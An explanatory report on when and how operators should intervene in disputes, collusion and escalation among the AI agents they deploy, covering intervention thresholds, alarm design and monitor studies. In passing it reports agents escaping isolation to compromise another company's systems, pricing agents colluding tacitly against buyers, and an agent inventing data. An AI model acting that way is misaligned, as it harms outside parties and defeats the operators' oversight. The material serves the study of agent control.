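# When operators should intervene in conflicts among the AI agents they deploy

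## Agents, operators and the ways an operator can intervene

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps with little human guidance. Most agents now in use run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step (for example, by running code, sending a message or placing an order), and the model reads the result and plans again.

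Companies now run many agents at once, and those agents interact. Inside firms this mostly happens by accident. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies for the Australian government in 2026, had not yet seen one that deliberately connects agents across its business functions, but agents working for different people do encounter one another in shared documents, calendars and code. In markets, agents interact by design, since a pricing agent exists to react to its rivals. In either setting, two coding agents with contradictory tasks may undo each other's work, one agent may take advantage of another, or several may settle into behaviour that benefits them and costs somebody else money. The organisation running the agents has to decide whether, when and how forcefully to intervene. Few authors have written about exactly this decision, and most of the relevant arguments come from work on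 markets, online platforms and games.

### Principals, operators and third parties

An agent's principal is the person or firm on whose behalf it acts. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agents or runs the place where they meet, and that can pause, change or remove them. A company that sets an agent to check its own invoices is both, but the two often differ. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the human user, whose request starts and limits the work, from the deploying organisation, which chooses the model and tools, sets policies, issues credentials and carries operational responsibility. A user may therefore ask for something that the operator forbids. The paper focuses on deployers, but a marketplace that built none of the agents trading on it is also an operator, because it can suspend them.

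A third party is anyone affected by the agents' dealings who is neither the operator nor a principal of one of the agents. The usual example is a shopper who pays a price set by a selling agent.

### What the operator can see and command

Operators differ a good deal in how much they can control. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents share, which gives three possible situations for an operator.

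An operator that owns every agent can write each agent's instructions, read all the logs and halt the whole system. In practice it sees less than this suggests, because agents act faster than people can read and the record of a decision is scattered across many agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an extreme case from an internal OpenAI test in July 2026. Some 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. An operator can also be wrong about owning every agent. If a customer sends their own agent to the operator's help desk, the operator controls only one side of the conversation.

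An operator may instead run a marketplace or platform where agents serve different customers. Large retailers on Amazon's marketplace already use pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. The operator of such a platform sees every price and order, and any message that passes through its systems. It sees the agents' instructions or reasoning only if its terms oblige sellers to hand them over. It can delay, suspend or exclude an agent, but it cannot rewrite one that belongs to somebody else.

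An operator may instead have a single agent dealing with strangers' agents. It sees only its own agent's side of each exchange and can restrain only that agent. It may not know who runs the others. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Once a deal has closed or data has left the operator's systems, the operator cannot reverse this alone; it needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court.

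### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most widely used classification of failures among agents. It groups failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an older model, on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. Although each car followed a sound rule, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

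*Conflict* is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It includes any outcome that could be changed to make some agent better off without making another worse off (in economics, an outcome off the Pareto frontier). Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Many conflicts are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all act that way.

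*Collusion* is cooperation that people did not want. It is typically secret and harmful to somebody else. The parties may collude explicitly, by exchanging messages about it, or tacitly, by each reacting to what the other does.

The division matters to an operator because the remedies differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as an engineering fault that shared protocols and better error handling can address, whereas conflict and collusion arise because an action benefits the agents that take it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models improve but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, so an operator should not rely on the next model to stop its agents from colluding.

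*Exploitation* occurs when one agent uses another's weakness to gain at the expense of that agent or its principal. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds a bargaining strategy around it, which is more likely when one side has a stronger model or better information. The broad definition of conflict can miss exploitation because a lopsided bargain may lie on the Pareto frontier, where making the bargain fairer would leave the winner worse off.

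*Escalation* is a sequence in which each side answers the other with a more damaging step. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models governed eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Something milder happens with shared resources, where one agent's overuse prompts the others to take more. An operator that waits to intervene may therefore face a larger conflict than the one it first noticed.

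Collusion differs from the other conflicts here because the colluding agents agree with each other, and their conflict is with outsiders. An operator that watches only for disputes between agents will miss it. The operator may even welcome it, since the firm that deploys a colluding agent usually profits at consumers' expense.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two agents sell the same item, which costs each of them 10 per unit. Each of 100 buyers buys one unit from the cheaper seller, provided the price is no more than 15. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly between the sellers. For simplicity, each seller can charge only 14 or 15.

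| Prices | Seller A earns | Seller B earns | Buyers save, compared with paying 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 15 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| A at 14, B at 15 | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| A at 15, B at 14 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Both at 14 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

When both sellers charge 15, each serves 50 buyers at a margin of 5 and earns 250. If only A drops its price to 14, it serves all 100 buyers at a margin of 4 and earns 400. If B has already dropped to 14, A earns 200 by matching that price and nothing by staying at 15. So 14 is the better choice for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, because when both choose 14 they earn 200 each instead of the 250 they could have earned at 15.

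The buyers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate. Every row of the table adds up to 500, so the price affects only how that value is divided. The 100 that the sellers lose goes to the buyers. The price could fall further if the sellers can choose any whole number, because undercutting is still profitable when both charge 14 or 13. It stops being profitable at 12, where a seller that drops to 11 doubles its customers but halves its margin. The price of 15 is therefore supracompetitive, meaning that it is above the price that would prevail if the sellers competed.

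Whether a price of 14 counts as a failure therefore depends on whose interests one includes. Both sellers would gain by moving to 15, so the outcome fits the definition of conflict if only their interests count. Once the buyers are included, no change would benefit everyone, and the failure would be the move to 15, which is collusion.

Repetition makes the high price stable. Suppose the sellers meet every day and each responds to a price cut by permanently cutting its own price. A seller that undercuts earns 150 more on the first day (400 instead of 250) and 50 less on every later day. It is level by the end of the fourth day and behind from the fifth. Two agents that take next week's profit into account can learn this by trial and error and hold the price at 15. This is tacit collusion, which involves no conversation that the operator could find.

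### From watching to removal

An intervention is any step by which the operator changes the course of the agents' interaction. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for temporary changes after which the system resumes, as when a driver halts a self-parking car until a group of children has passed. The list of steps for an operator facing a dispute should also include permanent ones. It starts with observing, although observing is strictly a preparation for intervening.

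| Step | What the operator does | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads logs, messages and prices | There is nothing to undo |
| Ask | Requires an agent or its principal to explain, or to supply evidence | No, but it costs little |
| Warn | States a rule or threatens a penalty | It can withdraw the threat, but the agents may still act on what they learned |
| Slow down | Delays transactions or caps the rate of actions | Yes, apart from missed opportunities |
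| Change information or incentives | Hides rivals' prices, sets quotas, charges fees | It can restore the old rules, though perhaps not the old behaviour |
| Pause | Halts the agents and keeps their memory and work | Yes, apart from missed deadlines |
| Reset or replace | Clears an agent's memory or substitutes another agent | Only if it saved a copy |
| Remove | Shuts an agent down or bans it | It can readmit the agent, but lost customers and deals may not return |

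Published schemes follow a similar order. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists six responses to an action that an agent proposes: allow it, monitor it, require evidence, pass it to a person, pause, or deny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) runs from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination, and leaves it to deployers to set the level of anomaly that triggers each. (How to set such a threshold is a calculation in its own right.)

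Undoing an intervention is different from undoing what the agents did. An operator can lift a pause in a second, but pausing does not recover a payment already sent. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* therefore treats rollback, which means restoring an earlier state, as a separate remedy, not a stronger form of refusal. Rollback can also do harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by what can be restored afterwards, describes an operator who restores an old copy of a file and erases a colleague's later work. Rollback can be incomplete too, since readers may remember a public message after it is deleted.

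A stronger step does not always do more good. If the marketplace in the example pauses both sellers for a day to stop them charging 15, it prevents an overcharge of 100 but destroys 500 of trade. If it removes one seller, the collusion ends at once, but the remaining seller can keep charging 15 because it has no rival.

Mild steps can fail because agents may ignore them. In 2025 four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace, spent four days hunting for a list of 93 contacts that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had invented. Another agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. People repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the search ended only when a human stepped in, after each agent had spent more than eight hours on it. Reid and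 colleagues report that the organisers later banned o3 after months of similar inventions.

The interventions available to an operator depend on what it controls. An operator that owns every agent can use all of them. A marketplace can use most of them on its own platform, but it cannot reset a customer's agent. An operator that owns only one of the agents involved can do what it likes with that agent, but it can only question the others, warn them or refuse to deal with them. If an operator shuts down an agent that has launched helpers, the helpers may keep running unless the shutdown signal reaches them too.

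Many operators may lack a usable stop. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI of all kinds and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but did not, they usually lacked the technical capacity to do so rather than the legal authority.

An off switch alone is a poor substitute for milder steps. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) calls a group of agents reversible only while some authorised intervention can make a forbidden effect rare and preserve the service people need from the group. In its example, a logistics operator must be able to keep dispatches out of a closed region while deliveries continue elsewhere. By that standard, an operator who can only shut everything down has already lost the kind of control that matters, even if the switch works.

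## How to work out when intervening costs less than waiting

An operator that notices a suspicious pattern among its agents rarely knows whether the pattern is harmful. Two sellers whose prices rise together may be colluding, or their supplier may have raised its prices to both. Intervening would disrupt honest trade if the sellers are innocent, while waiting would leave buyers overpaying if they are colluding. The usual approach in decision theory is to estimate how much damage each mistake would do, then work out how probable the harm has to be before intervening is expected to do less damage than waiting.

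### The intervention threshold

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the pattern is harmful
- H, the harm still to come if nobody intervenes
- e, the chance that the intervention prevents that harm
- C, the cost of disturbing agents that were doing nothing wrong

If the pattern is harmful, intervening saves e·H on average. If it is innocent, intervening costs C. So the operator should expect to do better by intervening when

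p·e·H > (1 − p)·C

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(e·H + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (e·H + C)

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. It falls when the harm is larger or the remedy works better, and it rises when a mistaken intervention would do more damage. A more accurate alarm improves the operator's estimate of p but doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on what happens once the operator acts.

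The formula treats the cost of disturbing guilty agents as zero. It also omits costs that the operator incurs whether or not the agents are guilty, such as staff time. If those costs total K, the threshold becomes (C + K) / (e·H + C). The formula also compares intervening now only with never intervening, which matters a good deal for steps that the operator cannot undo.

### A worked example

Suppose a marketplace operator suspects that two pricing agents are colluding to keep prices high. If they are, buyers would overpay by $200,000 over the coming months. The operator can force both agents onto fixed prices for a month, which it believes has a 60% chance of ending the collusion. If the sellers are innocent, the fixed prices cost them $30,000 in lost business. Intervening therefore costs less than waiting if the probability of collusion is above 30,000 / (0.6 × 200,000 + 30,000), or 20%.

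To estimate p, the operator needs to know how common collusion is and how often its alarm goes off for colluding and for innocent pairs. Suppose 2% of seller pairs on the marketplace collude, and the alarm flags 90% of colluding pairs and 5% of innocent ones. Among 1,000 pairs, the alarm flags 18 of the 20 that collude and 49 of the 980 that are innocent. So 18 of the 67 alarms are real, which makes p about 27%. This is above the 20% threshold, so the operator should intervene, even though nearly three in four of its interventions will hit innocent sellers.

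Now suppose the operator estimates that a month of fixed prices works only 30% of the time. The threshold rises to 33%, so the same alarm no longer justifies fixing prices, even though nothing about the sellers has changed. The operator should investigate instead.

If a short pause costs innocent sellers $3,000 and also works 30% of the time, its threshold is 3,000 / (60,000 + 3,000), or about 5%.

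| Step | e | C | Threshold | Expected gain per alarm when p is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices for a month | 0.6 | $30,000 | 20% | $10,300 |
| Fixed prices for a month, less effective | 0.3 | $30,000 | 33% | −$5,800 |
| Short pause | 0.3 | $3,000 | 5% | $13,900 |

The pause is better than the month of fixed prices even when fixed prices are twice as likely to work. A step that passes the threshold is better than doing nothing, but a milder step may be better still. With these numbers, the pause is the best choice when p is between about 5% and 31%, and fixed prices are better above that.

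The pause costs little because the operator can lift it. For a reversible step, C covers only the business lost while the step lasts, while for a permanent one it includes everything an innocent agent would have earned afterwards. An operator can therefore reasonably take reversible steps on weak evidence, as long as they work often enough. If the pause worked only 1% of the time, its threshold would be 60%.

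The base rate is probably the least reliable number here, because undetected collusion never enters the operator's records. If one pair in 200 colludes instead of one in 50, p after the same alarm is only about 8%, and the pause is the only step in the table that is still worthwhile.

The answer also depends on whose losses the operator counts. In this example, the buyers bear the harm. An operator that counts only its own losses, say $10,000 in refunds, would get a threshold of 83% for the more effective version of fixed prices and would almost never use them.

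### Why the risk of harm is not enough

Many monitoring systems leave out e and step in whenever an agent's estimated probability of failure passes a fixed level. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that even a perfectly calibrated estimate of risk does not settle when to intervene. That depends on the "intervention advantage", which is the expected value of the outcome if the operator intervenes minus the expected value if the agent carries on, or p·e·H − (1 − p)·C in the notation above. For example, two agents may be equally likely to make a mistake, but an email sent to the wrong person is much harder to reverse than opening the wrong file.

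*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor for a single agent makes better decisions when it learns to predict how much an intervention would help instead of whether the agent will fail. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, changing only this prediction target cut regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions, from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, intervening meant handing the task to a stronger model. The monitor that predicted benefit handed over less often than the one that predicted failure (35% of the time against 48%), yet more tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

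Better calibration would not have closed the gap, because any rule based only on the risk score must treat two cases with the same score alike, however accurate the score is.

The value of intervening also varies by type of work. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses an agent's failed run and corrects the agent during a second attempt. The system helped most on banking tasks, which involve long sequences of actions that change accounts. It made no difference on airline tasks, because legitimate exploration can look like an agent losing track of its task. An operator will therefore probably need different estimates of e and C for different parts of its business.

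### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that detection is not enough. The researchers trained a small model, called a critic, to watch an agent at work and predict whether it would fail. Given one failing case and one successful case, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94% of the time. When it put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

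The researchers ran three agents on the same tasks with and without the critic. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the critic lowered the success rate of the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 by 26 percentage points, from 64% to about 38%. The GLM-4.7 agent lost zero to four points, depending on the kind of intervention, and the Qwen-3-8B agent lost two to seven. No version of the critic improved any of the three.

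To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues use two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues. The disruption rate d is the share of sound runs that it spoils. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, the success rate changes by p·r − (1 − p)·d, which is positive only when

p > d / (r + d)

This is the same intervention threshold, for the special case in which rescuing a task gains as much as spoiling one loses. If interventions rarely help an agent recover and often throw it off, its threshold is close to 100%, and a better critic does not lower it.

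Most of the damage came from the interruptions themselves. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the critic lowered the success rate from 57% to 51%, while interrupting equally often at random lowered it to 49%. In nearly all the spoiled runs, the system intervened at the first or second step. The agent already had the right answer, took the interruption as a sign that it was wrong, and switched to another strategy. Forbidding interventions before the sixth step gave 53%, about as good as the critic's best setting.

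Perfect foresight would also have helped only a little. If the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by four to eight points, while running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have added seven to eleven. Running tasks twice suits agents that write reports or draft code, but it does not work for agents that trade with real customers, because the first trade has already happened.

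Vasudev and colleagues recommend that an operator run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without intervention, before switching on a critic. They tried this on ALFWorld, where the agent failed about 89% of the time. The pilot gave r of about 12% and d of about 56%, which put the threshold at about 82%. The failure rate was above this threshold, so they could expect intervention to help. It did help in the full run of 202 tasks, though the best statistically significant gain was only 2.8 points.

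This is a modest success for the method. The gain was close to the smallest the experiment could detect, and the paper treats it only as evidence of direction. The pilot's margin was also thin. If r had been 7% instead of 12%, a difference of about two rescued tasks in a run of 50, the agent would have been right at the threshold. The evidence that intervention can do harm is much stronger than the evidence that a pilot can find the cases where it helps.

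### From one agent to a group

The condition also applies to groups of agents, since it only weighs cases rescued against cases spoilt, but the measured rates, r and d, do not carry over. Vasudev and colleagues studied single agents, and they warn that these rates are unlikely to transfer even from question-answering to coding.

When agents deal with one another, preventing harm and avoiding disruption no longer matter equally. A marketplace may care far more about stopping one case of collusion than about sparing one innocent pair a day's interruption. If preventing a harm is worth 50 times as much as avoiding a disruption, ALFWorld's values of r and d give a threshold of about 9% instead of 82%. The discouraging results on HotPotQA therefore imply that, when harm is rare, an operator can justify intervening only if the harm is much worse than the disruption (a large H) or the intervention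 is gentle, not that operators should leave groups alone.

Success also becomes harder to define, because an intervention that helps the buyers hurts the colluding sellers. The operator has to decide whose outcomes to include in r and d before measuring them.

A pilot is also harder to run, because an operator cannot repeat a week of trading the way Vasudev and colleagues could repeat an agent's task. The operator could intervene in randomly chosen groups and compare them with the rest, but if agents in the two sets trade with each other, the intervention will affect both.

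Finally, errors spread. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of this. Let a be the share of actions that agents take without human review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action considered alone. Unreviewed errors feed into other unreviewed actions, so the harm per action is h·(1 + βa), where β measures how strongly errors spread. The total cost per action is

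c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when h exceeds the review cost, c, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, partial review can be best. With β at 1.5, the operator should review about a fifth of actions when h is roughly a third of c, and more than nine-tenths when h is 80% of c. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because nobody has measured β or h in a real deployment. But it seems right that operators should review more when errors spread, because in a connected group H should include the later damage an error causes, which lowers the threshold for intervening.

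### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

So far we have assumed that the operator gets one alarm and makes one decision. In practice, the operator watches a stream of prices, messages or actions and can intervene at any point. Waiting for more evidence reduces mistakes but lets harm continue.

Waiting can also raise or lower the threshold. If the $200,000 in the example builds up evenly over 100 days, only $100,000 of it is left to prevent after 50 days, and the threshold for the more effective version of fixed prices has risen from 20% to 33%. An operator that waits to gather more evidence will therefore need stronger evidence to justify intervening. In an escalating dispute, the threshold may fall instead, because the harm still to come can grow from one exchange to the next.

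A standard method for watching a stream is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, applies it to groups of agents. It works as follows:

1. Choose a signal and find its normal average, the baseline.
2. Choose a slack, δ, which is the amount of drift to ignore.
3. At each step, take the signal, subtract the baseline and the slack, and add the result to a running sum.
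4. If the sum is below zero, set it to zero.
5. If the sum exceeds a chosen level h, raise an alarm and start again from zero.

This h is the alarm level, not the harm per action above. Suppose the operator tracks how often one seller matches the other's price changes within an hour. The baseline is 0.30, the slack is 0.05 and the alarm level is 0.50.

| Day | Share of changes matched | Share minus 0.35 | Running sum |
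|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.55 (alarm) |

No single day here is conclusive, but four raised days in a row are enough. If normal days had followed one odd day, the subtraction would have brought the total back down. A monitor without that subtraction can become useless. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested one that built up a "frustration" score from a coding agent's actions. Because of faults that Modgil later reported, the score could rise but never fall. In all five runs it passed its limit within the first two-thirds of the run and stayed above it, and the three alarms that depended on such scores went off on 39% to 83% of actions.

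The alarm level h sets the trade-off between speed and false alarms. If the signal rises permanently by Δ above its baseline, the sum grows by Δ − δ per step, so the alarm comes after roughly h / (Δ − δ) steps. For a rise of 0.20, the delay is about 3.3 days. Doubling h to 1.0 makes false alarms rarer but doubles the delay to 6.7 days.

Buyers overpay by $2,000 a day, and fixed prices would prevent 60% of that, so 3.3 extra days cost about $4,000 for each colluding pair. For the 18 colluding pairs that the alarm catches, the delay costs $72,000. Disturbing an innocent pair costs $30,000, so the higher level saves money overall if it spares at least three of the 49 innocent pairs.

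Alqithami suggests several signals for groups: how unequally rewards fall among the agents, how strongly any two agents' actions depend on each other (a possible sign of collusion), and how far a queue exceeds the capacity of a shared resource. The system also adjusts the alarm threshold h automatically, raising it after an alarm and lowering it slightly otherwise, until alarms occur at the rate the designer chose. This is convenient, but if real violations become common, the system raises h and reports fewer of them. The evidence comes entirely from simulations of two simple games, and the paper gives two median detection delays, 71 steps and 9 steps, without reconciling them. Operators should use the method but measure its detection delay themselves.

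### Betting against innocence

Repeated checking also makes false alarms accumulate. If a daily test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent pair, and the days are independent, it will have flagged about 95% of innocent pairs at least once after 60 days. The operator wants a limit on false alarms that holds over the whole monitoring period.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) achieves this with a rule that measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets at every step that the monitor will show a warning sign. The odds are fair if the agents are innocent, so in that case the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. If the gambler's total reaches $20, the operator has good reason to doubt that the agents are innocent. In general, to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below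 α, the operator intervenes when the total reaches $1/α.

Suppose that innocent agents trigger the warning sign on 10% of steps. One fair bet starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.5 when the sign appears and by 0.83 when it does not (0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83 is about 1). Four signs in a row take the stake past 20, and six take it past 100. If harmful agents trigger the sign half the time, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 8 steps and 100 after about 13. Raising the threshold for intervening from 20 to 100 cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% and adds about five steps of delay.

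Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to choose warning signs from past runs, such as a repeated action combined with a failed tool call. They tested the rule on a coding agent working through 120 software-repair tasks, with α at 1% and an allowance of about 10% for successful runs that look unusually bad. The rule stopped 29 of the 98 runs that were going to fail and 3 of the 22 that were going to succeed. It cut the text the model processed and produced by about a third. The false-alarm rate of 14% is a little above the target, but 22 runs are too few for the difference to mean much.

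Most of the stops were correct largely because about 82% of the runs would have failed anyway. In a marketplace where 2% of pairs collude, only about 4% of alarms from a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be correct, which is slightly too low to justify even the $3,000 pause.

The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, which would no longer hold if agents learned to avoid the warning signs. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies the betting approach directly to groups of agents. According to Chen and colleagues, it constructs the bets from differences in the agents' payoffs, or from how probable the observed behaviour is under different strategies. This seems better suited to detecting collusion, which may leave no failed tool calls or repeated actions to count.

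### Waiting before a step that cannot be undone

The threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting, but the operator can usually also find out more and then decide. This option adds little when a step is reversible, because the operator can act now and undo the step if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It matters more when the step is permanent, since acting now gives up the chance to use anything learned later.

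In the example of the two sellers, the operator might consider banning both pricing agents for good. A ban works 90% of the time but costs innocent sellers $60,000, so the threshold is 25%. Since p is 27%, which is above the threshold, the ban gains the operator about $4,500 per alarm on average.

Now suppose an analyst can examine the sellers' costs within a week. The analyst confirms the suspicion for 80% of colluding pairs and, mistakenly, for 20% of innocent ones. If the sellers are colluding, waiting causes a further $10,000 of harm. Of the 67 flagged pairs, the analyst will on average confirm about 14 that are colluding and 10 that are not, so p rises to 60% for a confirmed pair and falls to 8% for the others. If the operator bans only the confirmed pairs, its average gain is about $28,000 per alarm before paying the analyst. That is six times the gain from banning at once, which was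 itself better than doing nothing.

This holds only if the new evidence could change the decision and the harm doesn't happen too quickly. In the example, waiting is no longer the better choice once more than about two-thirds of the $200,000 would be lost during the week. When an agent is about to delete a database or publish private records, most of the harm happens at once, so waiting has no benefit. The best option is then often a reversible step that pauses the activity while somebody investigates, even if it is useless as a long-term remedy.

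Few of the sources on AI agents discuss irreversible mistakes by operators, such as banning an innocent agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* discusses irreversible mistakes by agents, and the same reasoning applies to operators.

### Who reads the signal

All of these methods assume that somebody can tell, at least afterwards, which cases called for intervention. Otherwise the operator cannot know that its alarm catches 90% of those cases and goes off falsely in 5% of the others.

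Modgil tested whether people agree on when to intervene. Three trained annotators read the same record of a coding agent taking 56 actions and, following the same written instructions, marked the points where somebody should have stepped in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, but no action was marked by all three and only six were marked by two. Their agreement scored 0.047 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator had at first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

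The figure comes from one run and three people, so it should carry little weight. The agent in that run also struggled for a long time before succeeding, which is perhaps the hardest kind of run to judge. Still, the result is a reason to prefer labels that record outcomes. Vasudev et al. and Chen et al. both labelled runs by whether the task eventually succeeded, which people can agree on much more easily than the right moment to interrupt. For groups of agents, the equivalent would be something like whether buyers overpaid, though that can be difficult to establish.

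Language models did not solve the problem either. Modgil asked several to judge the same 56 actions. A small model never recommended intervening. A Claude model recommended that the agent step back and reconsider at 6 of the actions in one test and at 13 in another with the same settings.

Models that monitor other agents respond to the downsides of intervening. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations in which one agent gratuitously insulted another that was doing competent work. The monitor could let the conversation continue or send a message to redirect the abusive agent. The researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened, and varied that number.

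| Conversations left unreviewed | Rate of intervention |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

In the terms used earlier, the researchers were raising K, the cost the operator incurs whether or not the suspicion is correct. A higher K should mean fewer interventions, and Cassel and colleagues consider the pattern reasonable. In three of the six conversations they tried, however, the monitor intervened at least 80% of the time at every value of K. The table covers the other three.

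More troubling for an operator, the models differed widely in how often they intervened. When intervening meant leaving 30 conversations unreviewed, GPT-5.5 intervened 24% of the time and Grok 4.3 97% of the time on the same three conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 intervened in 68% of cases in this comparison, against 48% in the table above, and results could shift considerably between runs with identical settings. Each model in effect applied its own threshold, which no operator had chosen. An operator that hands the whole decision to a model therefore sets its intervention policy when it picks the model, probably without noticing. It can avoid this by asking the model only for an estimate of p and comparing that with a threshold it has worked out itself.

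## The case for intervening early

An operator that intervenes early acts on suspicion, before anyone has confirmed that the agents are doing harm. Three organisations come close to recommending this. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents interact, held a workshop in Paris in 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The resulting memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, calls for continuous monitoring and for automated containment that responds at the speed of AI systems. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitors that follow agents' behaviour in real time and, when something looks wrong, either halt the agent or call in a person. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published an essay in 2025 on agents belonging to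 rival states, which calls for human oversight and protocols to manage escalation. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the SIPRI essay, so the three sources are not fully independent.

All three write about agents' failures in general, but together their reasons support intervening in disputes on weak evidence. The argument has four premises: agents act faster than people can review, outsiders bear much of the harm, copies of one model tend to fail together, and a short pause disrupts little. In the intervention threshold, C / (e·H + C), the first three premises raise H, the harm still to come, and the fourth keeps C small. If all four hold, the threshold is so low that even a faint suspicion passes it.

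### Agents act faster than people can review

The best evidence of how quickly automated systems can cause losses comes from trading software much older than today's AI agents. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened there on 1 August 2012. A technician installing new code had missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The old code on that server kept sending new orders for each customer order because it no longer registered when the customer's order was complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute.

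Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not show it. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

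Suppose that five minutes after the opening, with about $400 million still to lose, Knight had considered disconnecting the servers for an hour. Suppose also that this had a 90% chance of preventing the remaining losses, and would have cost $2 million in lost business if nothing was wrong. Disconnecting would have been justified if the probability that something was wrong exceeded 2 / (0.9 × 400 + 2), or about 0.6%, so a 1% chance would have been enough. Waiting for better evidence would have made little sense when each minute of delay could lose another $10 million.

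Knight's loss is weak evidence about conflict because it came from one firm's faulty program. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms' programs reacting to one another. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's market volume, whatever the price, so it sold more when other programs traded more. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

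The price of the E-Mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. People could not have debated and ordered a pause that quickly.

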